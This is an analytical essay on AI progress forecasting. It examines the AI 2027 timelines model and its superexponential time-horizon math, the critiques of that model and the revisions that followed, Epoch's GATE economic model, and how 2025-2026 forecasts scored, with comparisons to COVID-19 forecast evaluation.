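t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Solving for n gives the number of doublings after t months, and from that the time horizon H(t), where H₀ is the starting value:

n = ln(1 − 0.1t/4.5) / ln(0.9)

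H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ

As t approaches 45 months, the expression inside the first logarithm approaches zero and n grows without limit. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than 1. The 45 months start in March 2025, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

The starting value, H₀, doesn't affect that date because it only multiplies the result. The date depends on the first doubling time divided by the reduction per doubling, which here is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. A reduction of 5% would give 90 months, and 20% would give 22.5.

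The next table gives the time each curve takes to reach the authors' thresholds, before any AI R&D feedback. A work year is 2,000 hours.

| Required time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve AI reaches it only eight months later. Raising Lifland's threshold from 10 years to 1,000 would add four more months. Lifland was extremely unsure of this threshold, but it has little effect on the date in the superexponential runs.

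In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal derived this formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, working from the authors' description, which contained almost no equations. One reader had tried starting the authors' simulation at a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026. The formula explains why, since starting 60 billion times lower adds about eight months to Lifland's 37 months on the superexponential curve and more than 13 years on the exponential one.

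In practice the simulation stops at the threshold, so it never uses an infinite time horizon, and a curve can be a fair approximation over a short stretch even if it fails later. But if a model gives nearly the same date whether AI can do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond tasks, that date depends very little on what AI can do now. It depends mostly on the 10% figure, which the modelers chose by judgment and, in the first version, did not vary.

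### Adding AI R&D feedback

The model then speeds up every curve, including the one labeled exponential. Lifland assumed that AI already made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast as in 2024 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. In between, the code raises the multiplier exponentially with the share of the distance covered:

research speed = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(share covered)

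In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. The overall speedup is therefore the average of the algorithmic speedup and 1, and it rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 rate. With these values, the feedback cuts the remaining time to about 52% of what it would otherwise have been.

That was more than the authors intended. In December 2025 they disclosed a bug in the code, which should have applied the exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the research speed should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The correct formula would have reduced the remaining time to about 65% of its length, instead of 52%. They estimated that the bug shifted their median date by about nine months.

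The bug also explains one of titotal's objections. titotal ran the speedup formula backward to 2022 and found that it implied AI progress had since become about 66% faster, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The correction keeps the multiplier from falling below 1 at earlier dates, so that it levels off at 1, the speed of research without AI.

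Finally, the calculation adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than the public does. With every input at Lifland's median, the result is January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one.

The full simulation draws the inputs at random thousands of times, which produces a long tail of late dates. Its most likely year was 2026 and its median was August 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the authors' earlier most likely year, 2027, with a newer median and reporting the difference as a change of mind. The authors' forecasts had changed, but by less than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2028 for human-level AI when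 *AI 2027* came out, and Lifland's was 2031.

### The second method

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a more elaborate method, to which Lifland gave more weight. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compares AI systems with human experts. They estimated when AI would match the best people on these tasks, then listed what such an AI would still need to become a superhuman coder. It would have to handle longer tasks and larger codebases, work without automatic feedback, coordinate several projects, learn the company's own specialties, and become cheap and fast. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress, added an allowance for unknown problems, and applied the research speedup to the total.

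Lifland's median gaps add up to about 42 months. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated the same gaps, and their medians add up to about 75 months. Most of the difference comes from the estimates for working without feedback, larger codebases and unknown problems, for which there was little data. The method gave median dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

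The RE-Bench part had less influence than its place at the start suggests. A curve fitted to past scores showed AI matching the best people sometime in 2026, but titotal discovered that the simulation did not use this result. It used ranges of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. The fit also depended on an assumed maximum score. With a maximum slightly below the level of the best people, instead of a third above it, the curve would never have reached their level.

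Assuming a maximum was probably unavoidable, because the early part of a curve that levels off looks almost the same whatever its ceiling. The same is true of early case counts in an epidemic. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI already close to its maximum, at a score that people were known to beat easily.

### The critique and the reply

titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. AI 2027 had argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. If each doubling is 10% easier than the last, the later step has to be about 40% easier than the earlier one. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones. The recent acceleration in METR's data could come from a one-time boost in training,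 and it would in any case support many other accelerating curves. titotal fitted a different curve to the same data about equally well, and it gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030, when the superexponential curve gave an infinite one.

Another objection concerned a graph that the forecasters had shared to illustrate their forecast. It showed a rising time horizon, but no version of the timelines model had produced that curve. Others had plotted new AI models on the graph to show that the forecast was on track.

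Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent a typical run. They dropped an argument for superexponential growth based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, since titotal had shown that the shrinking delay was, if anything, evidence against it. They also agreed that it might be better to drop the RE-Bench step, and that they should have explained that their "exponential" case also accelerates once AI helps with research.

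They kept the assumption of superexponential growth. They argued that an AI able to do a 100-year project probably has nearly everything it needs for a 1,000-year one, whereas an AI that can do one day's work may lack much of what ten days' work requires. They admitted that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. Lifland had already revised the model in May so that superexponential growth usually starts later, at longer time horizons. titotal thought this made the model harder to justify, because the recent speedup in the data could no longer count as evidence for acceleration that had not started yet.

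Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* has since offered some support for the assumption that time horizons grow superexponentially. It argues that they already do on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can work for as long as it needs to. This could plausibly produce a time horizon with no upper limit, but it depends on the AI recognizing its mistakes, which is much harder when choosing research directions than when trying to pass a test suite.

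Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended the model as the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed where their dates came from and gave critics something specific to correct, as titotal had just done. They wanted more empirical support but saw no way to get it without leaving out important factors. They have a point about AI R&D feedback, since omitting it amounts to assuming it is zero.

But a more complete forecast isn't necessarily more accurate. In the COVID-19 hubs, many detailed models were less accurate than a flat line, which people learned only by scoring them. For the AI forecast, the obvious baseline is METR's exponential trend, and titotal argued that 11 data points could not support anything more complicated. Titotal had the better case about the particular curve, because neither the data nor the argument about long tasks gives a reason to choose a 10% reduction over some other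 size. The authors later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

Lifland's May revision moved the medians to February 2029 for the first method and March 2030 for the second. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months to the first method and 8 to the second.

### The AI Futures Model

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its separate models of timelines and takeoff with a single three-stage model.

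The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model still extrapolates the METR time horizon to a threshold, but as a function of effective compute instead of time. If computing power or research staff grows more slowly, so does the time horizon. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so faster coding helps less as experiments become the bottleneck.

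In the second stage AI acquires research taste, which here means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI software research without people. In the third stage AI improves itself, possibly up to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the best people at virtually every cognitive task by twice as much as the best people exceed the median professional.

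The speed of the last stage depends on a ratio, b. Each time AI doubles the speed of research, the next doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The time horizon curve uses the same kind of series. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, five doublings take about 17 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 20. If b is 1.2, five doublings take about 45 months, and the total time grows without limit as doublings are added.

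The *AI 2027* takeoff model used a b of about 0.7. In the new model, the median is 1.2 if only research taste improves, because good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. This estimate is very uncertain. In 38% of simulations b was below 1, and in 17% it was at least as favorable to fast takeoff as in the old model. Takeoff in the full model is also faster than b alone implies, because computing power grows and coding improves. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

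With every input at Lifland's median, the projected date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old superexponential version to December 2031. About two of the five years came from weaker AI R&D feedback before the superhuman coder, partly because the bug and the missing diminishing returns were corrected. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did the need for computing power in experiments. Changes to other inputs, mostly those for the time horizon, accounted for the rest.

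The model's date moved by five years largely because its builders found mistakes and omissions in it. They say that improving the model changed their views more than anything they had observed about AI since April. During COVID-19, by contrast, forecasters updated mainly because new counts arrived every week.

The new model kept superexponential growth as the default, on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Users can choose an exponential trend instead, which delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, if Kokotajlo's other inputs are unchanged. The assumption that titotal disputed therefore still changes the date by about as much as all the other corrections combined.

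The time horizon trend and recent growth in computing power come from data. The estimate of how quickly research taste improves is also based on historical data, on how fast AI moved through the human range on other skills. The modelers describe the remaining values, including the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, as intuitive guesses.

### The 2026 revisions

The dates moved earlier again within months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data played a large part this time. METR had revised its test suite and evaluated newer AI models, and AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed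 him.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the time horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that would fit such a system. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

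A simple version of the uplift method uses three estimates from Kokotajlo: AI currently makes coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in spring 2028.

This avoids a threshold that might be anywhere between a month and a thousand years, but the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder would take 44 months to arrive if the current uplift is 1.04, and 13 months if it is 4. The growth rate also rests partly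 on employees' estimates of their own productivity, which the authors suspect are too high.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried to choose the inputs before seeing the results, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

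The August version also simulates the training run that AI needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. All its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of the authors had tried to allow for government intervention, while others had assumed there would be none. The COVID-19 hubs would call these dates scenario projections, and turning them into forecasts would require a probability that nobody slows development down.

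### GATE, an economic model

The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power and staff as inputs. *GATE* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, instead calculates how much an economy would invest in AI. Its three modules feed into one another.

The first turns money into effective compute. Companies can buy chips, or pay for research that improves chips and software. For software the equation is

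growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is software efficiency, I is research spending and θ sets the overall pace. A positive φ means progress gets harder as software improves, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. If spending rose in proportion to S, the growth rate would be proportional to S^(λ − φ). Progress would then accelerate if λ were larger than φ and slow down if λ were smaller. The AI Futures Project's b reflects the same balance between growing research effort and harder problems.

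In *GATE*, a developer can also get the same performance from a smaller training run by letting the AI work longer on each task, which uses more computation. Suppose every hundredfold increase in computation per task replaces a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that can use 100 times as much computation per task then performs like one trained with 10³¹ FLOP. This substitution works only over a few factors of ten, so harder tasks eventually require a larger training run.

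The second module uses effective compute to calculate the share of work tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates the effect on the economy. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for more chips and research, and these lead to further automation. Growth is held back by the tasks AI still cannot do and by the rising costs of expanding chip production quickly.

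Some inputs are observable. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations per year for each dollar. Studies found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. But the effective compute needed to automate all work is a judgment, as it was for Davidson, and so is how far AI can substitute for people. Epoch AI put the model online so that users could change these values. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median settings give a date of 2034 for human-level AI.

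*GATE* leaves out training data, new kinds of work and productivity growth from anything other than AI. Its largest simplification is that a single benevolent planner chooses all investment to give people the most consumption over time. In the standard version the planner also knows in advance how AI will develop, whereas real investors compete with each other and have to guess. Epoch AI provides an optional version in which the planner is unsure how much computing power automation requires and learns from results. Epoch AI expects that such uncertainty would tend to reduce investment and slow automation.

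## How have forecasts of AI progress scored so far?

It is too early to score most of the takeoff dates in these models, but many predictions for 2025 and 2026 have come due. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted somewhat faster progress overall than occurred. Other forecasters were roughly right about AI capabilities in 2025 but mostly underestimated them in 2026, and most greatly underestimated revenue.

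### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario after its first nine months. They found that progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents would be useful to companies but unreliable.

A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, in the scenario, published in April 2025, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and $500 billion by October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace.

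*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power mostly grew at the predicted pace.

The measure closest to takeoff, how much AI speeds up AI software research, was far behind. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, this uplift was at only 17% of the prediction. They explain that this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

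For the METR time horizon, the score depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' timelines model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve in the graph they shared in 2025, which titotal objected to. A COVID-19 hub would have avoided this ambiguity by scoring a single time-stamped file.

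The overall figure also depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. The mean across all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. If the seven had all been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged about 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counts once instead of seven times, which gives 58% to 66%. They argue that the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power can achieve, so predictions of the amount shouldn't dominate the grade. That's sensible, but with so few predictions, the choice of average changes the result by up to 26 percentage points.

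The authors then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

Here 2025.25 is the start of April 2025. The scenario's takeoff runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, and at 65% of the pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

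The formula stretches the whole scenario by the same factor. But the scenario's 2027 events depend on AI speeding up its own development, and a valuation or a benchmark score from 2025 is weak evidence of how strong that effect will be.

### A higher grade in August

Estimates of the pace rose during 2026. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that it now looked more like 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method.

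Part of that increase came from a change in which predictions were scored. The authors had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Old predictions become less informative about the current pace, but removing them means the February and August figures measure different things. The largest remaining miss was on public attention to AI. A survey used to track it had shown no increase, although the authors thought attention had grown.

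### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A few people with a shared view wrote *AI 2027*. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked a larger group to forecast developments in AI that year, and 421 people took part. They were not typical of the public or of forecasters. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
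|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

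The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some of the outcomes are slightly uncertain, since the RE-Bench score comes from one AI model on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of that model's strongest competitors.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, while public concern barely rose. Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk rating in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. These answers scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three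 events are too few to conclude much.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of fairly good data therefore did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

### Forecasts for 2026

The errors were larger in 2026, and most were underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October, including the author's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

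In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other members of the forecasting panel expected. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right in predicting 40% for the end of 2025.

AI solved open problems in mathematics even further ahead of forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

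Revenue again exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

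Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a steady number of points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

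COVID-19 forecasters also tended to predict too few cases while cases were rising, but they then failed to anticipate when cases would start to fall. The AI forecasts come almost entirely from a period of rapid growth, so they give little evidence of how well the same forecasters would do if progress slowed.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are easier to judge as probabilities. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, then scored the forecasts in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Among the easier tasks, AI had solved the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and beaten a Pokémon game, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It looked likely to make a four-minute video by December, but it was unclear whether it could organize a child's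 birthday party.

Among the harder tasks, AI was far from being able to organize a wedding, but it had arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal. The mathematics result was ambiguous because Cotra's forecast was about writing a publishable paper, and some readers doubted that AI could explain its proofs well enough.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The probabilities held up fairly well. They implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December, and by August about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones were done.

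### Two years of changing dates

Forecasters moved their takeoff dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that progress that year had not been unusually fast, and that full automation of AI R&D before 2028 now seemed to require an advance large enough to break the trend. The *AI 2027* forecasters also moved to later dates, partly because of corrections to their model.

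| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely 2027 | Likely 2027 |

The first and last milestones are harder to reach than an Automated Coder, so both shifts were larger than the differences between the dates. FutureSearch's forecasters changed their forecast much less. Their *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) moved their median for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

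The November revision followed a study by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to the public results, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4 times.

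Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In February, AI's contribution to research had been further behind the scenario than any other measure. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, an AI that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

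Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. If METR's estimate is right, this was a serious miss over a short horizon. But METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3, which would be a much smaller miss. The forecasters considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

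One of their new forecasts keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about as much as METR found. Its median for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Filtering simulations is a standard way to update a model, but this forecast discards nearly all of them and relies on the few that were improbable under the model. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

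### Fewer outcomes and no fixed baseline

The COVID-19 hubs scored millions of predictions. The outcomes were far from independent, since Omicron reached every state within weeks, but they still covered several waves in dozens of places. AI forecasts can be tested against only one course of AI progress, and perhaps a few dozen questions have resolved. Many of the answers also depend on the same few AI models. One strong release can raise the scores in math, coding and computer use at once, so five benchmarks may provide little more evidence than one or two.

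Prediction intervals are hard to check with so few outcomes. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts had outcomes inside the stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. The COVID-19 evaluations had enough outcomes to show clearly which teams were overconfident.

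*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has no intervals to check. It describes one possible future, centered on the authors' most likely year instead of their later medians. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, one of the co-authors suggested thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If so, events should turn out slower than the scenario about four times in five, so progress at 70% to 90% of its pace is no evidence of a mistake. It is also hard to say what pace would have been evidence of one.

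None of these reviews systematically compared the forecasters with a baseline. A fairer baseline than a flat line would continue the recent growth rate, because AI capabilities have kept rising and a flat line would be too easy to beat. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives revenue growth for leading AI companies of 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, which is enough for a rough test.

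The AI Digest survey gave its respondents a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, partly based on figures from August 2024. Multiplying that by the trend growth of 3.2 times gives $15 billion for the end of 2025, close to their median of $16 billion. Epoch AI later put the true starting value at $6.4 billion, which would have given about $20 billion. Old data therefore explains part of the error, but the actual figure of $30.4 billion was well above the trend from either starting value. The trend was too slow again in 2026. Growth of 4.7 times a year from $30.4 billion would have given about $66 billion by midyear, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion in July.

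For the METR time horizon, the result depends on which trend one continues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Extrapolating from there to April 2026 gives 54 minutes if the horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run rate at the time, and 3.3 hours if it doubles every 3.5 months, the rate since 2024. According to Todd, the true value passed 3 hours that month, whereas most of the panel's forecasters expected it to reach 3 hours only by the end of the year. METR changed its tests in between, so the comparison is approximate, but continuing the newer trend would have beaten most of the forecasters. In early 2025, however, the data did not show that the newer trend was the right one to follow.

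### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark saturates when AI scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. Todd predicted 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, and AI reached 94% in September 2026. Comparing the scores in 2030 would show an error of at most three points, even though the forecast's timing was off by more than three years.

The highest possible score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems have errors, and the models it had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% for 2025 was thus close to the highest possible score. Results can't exceed a forecast this close to the maximum by much, so such forecasts look more accurate than they are.

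Measuring error in time, as the pace multiplier does, helps only until AI systems reach the maximum score on a test. Forecasters then have to switch to a harder test, for which there may be no old forecasts to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not grade *AI 2027* on several benchmarks they now consider important, because those benchmarks did not exist when they wrote it. They also expect time horizons to become harder to measure as AI improves. Changes in testing altered what reported COVID-19 case counts meant, but there was always a new weekly count to compare with the forecast.

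### What remains unscored about takeoff

The METR study is the first substantial outside evidence on AI R&D feedback, but it measures how fast AI is improving now, not whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up four to nine times to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on computing power. The speedup then has to keep growing to maintain that pace as the easier ideas run out. Cotra thinks the speedup may already be about tenfold, and employees' informal estimates average about twelvefold. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the speedup continuing to grow, which one year of faster progress cannot establish.

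Even the cause of the acceleration is disputed. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of it. Tadepalli's larger objection is that evidence about automating AI research does not show how soon AI that can automate this research would match the best experts in every other field. That step might need data from the outside world that AI research alone cannot supply. People who expect a slow takeoff mostly doubt this step, so METR's findings give them little reason to change their minds.

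Forecasts of how long takeoff will last are also untested, whether takeoff is measured from Davidson's threshold of 20% of cognitive tasks or from the Automated Coder. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should be easier to score than most, since it has a date and a fairly clear milestone. But it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its authors are urging companies and governments to slow down. If a substantial slowdown happens, the date alone won't show whether the forecast was right.

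## How far ahead can a model of AI progress see?

The US hub combined COVID-19 forecasts only up to four weeks ahead. The CDC chose this limit because forecasts at that distance were still useful and could meet a minimum standard of accuracy (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*). Models of AI takeoff forecast years ahead, sometimes decades.

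Whether it is reasonable to forecast AI progress years ahead depends on how quickly the growth rate changes. COVID-19 cases could go from fast growth to decline within weeks, while AI trends have been much steadier. By a rough calculation, a two-year forecast of the METR time horizon is about as uncertain as a four-week forecast of COVID-19 cases. But the calculation assumes that the growth rate will keep changing gradually, which is the main point in dispute.

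### Why errors grow with the forecast horizon

Suppose a quantity starts at y₀ and grows by g doublings per unit of time. After a time h, the forecast horizon, it has reached a level y given by

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + g × h

If the growth rate g is constant but the forecaster knows it only to within a standard deviation s, the error in log₂ y at horizon h has a standard deviation of s × h. This is an error in the number of doublings, so the error in y compounds. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2 after one year is wrong by a factor of 4 after two years and 8 after three.

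Growth rates also drift. The simplest way to model this is a random walk, in which the rate moves up or down by a small random amount in each short period, and the variance of the total change is q per unit of time. A change at time u affects growth for the remaining h − u, so early changes matter most. Adding up their effects gives

∫₀ʰ q(h − u)² du = qh³/3

variance of log₂ y = s²h² + qh³/3

At short forecast horizons, most of the error comes from not knowing the current growth rate. Beyond h = 3s²/q, most of it comes from future changes, and better data about the present can't remove that error.

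The uncertainty in the hub's baseline forecast grew more slowly. Ray and colleagues describe the baseline as a random walk in the weekly count, so if the weekly changes are independent, its spread is about twice as large at four weeks as at one. The forecast error caused by a wrong growth rate, measured in doublings, grows at least fourfold over the same period. A modeler whose intervals widened only as fast as the baseline's would therefore become overconfident at longer horizons.

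### How steady AI's growth has been

Estimates of the METR time horizon's doubling time have shortened slightly over the years. The first three rows below are Redwood Research's estimates from August 2025. The last is from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and has a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
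| Long-run trend | 210 days | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 2.7 |
| After 2023, on 2026 data | 129 days | 2.8 |

Growth in time horizons has also never reversed. According to titotal, GPT-3 had an 80% time horizon of 2 seconds. The best models passed 3 hours in April 2026, after more than twelve doublings.

The rate over a short period is harder to estimate. METR's first estimate of the doubling time from 2024 onward was 3.5 months, or about 107 days, far below Redwood's 185 days for 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the 2026 revision, notes that METR had only six data points for that early estimate. In the revision, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new time horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend through them was much steeper. The post estimates growth at about tenfold per year, compared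 with 3.3-fold under the old seven-month doubling time.

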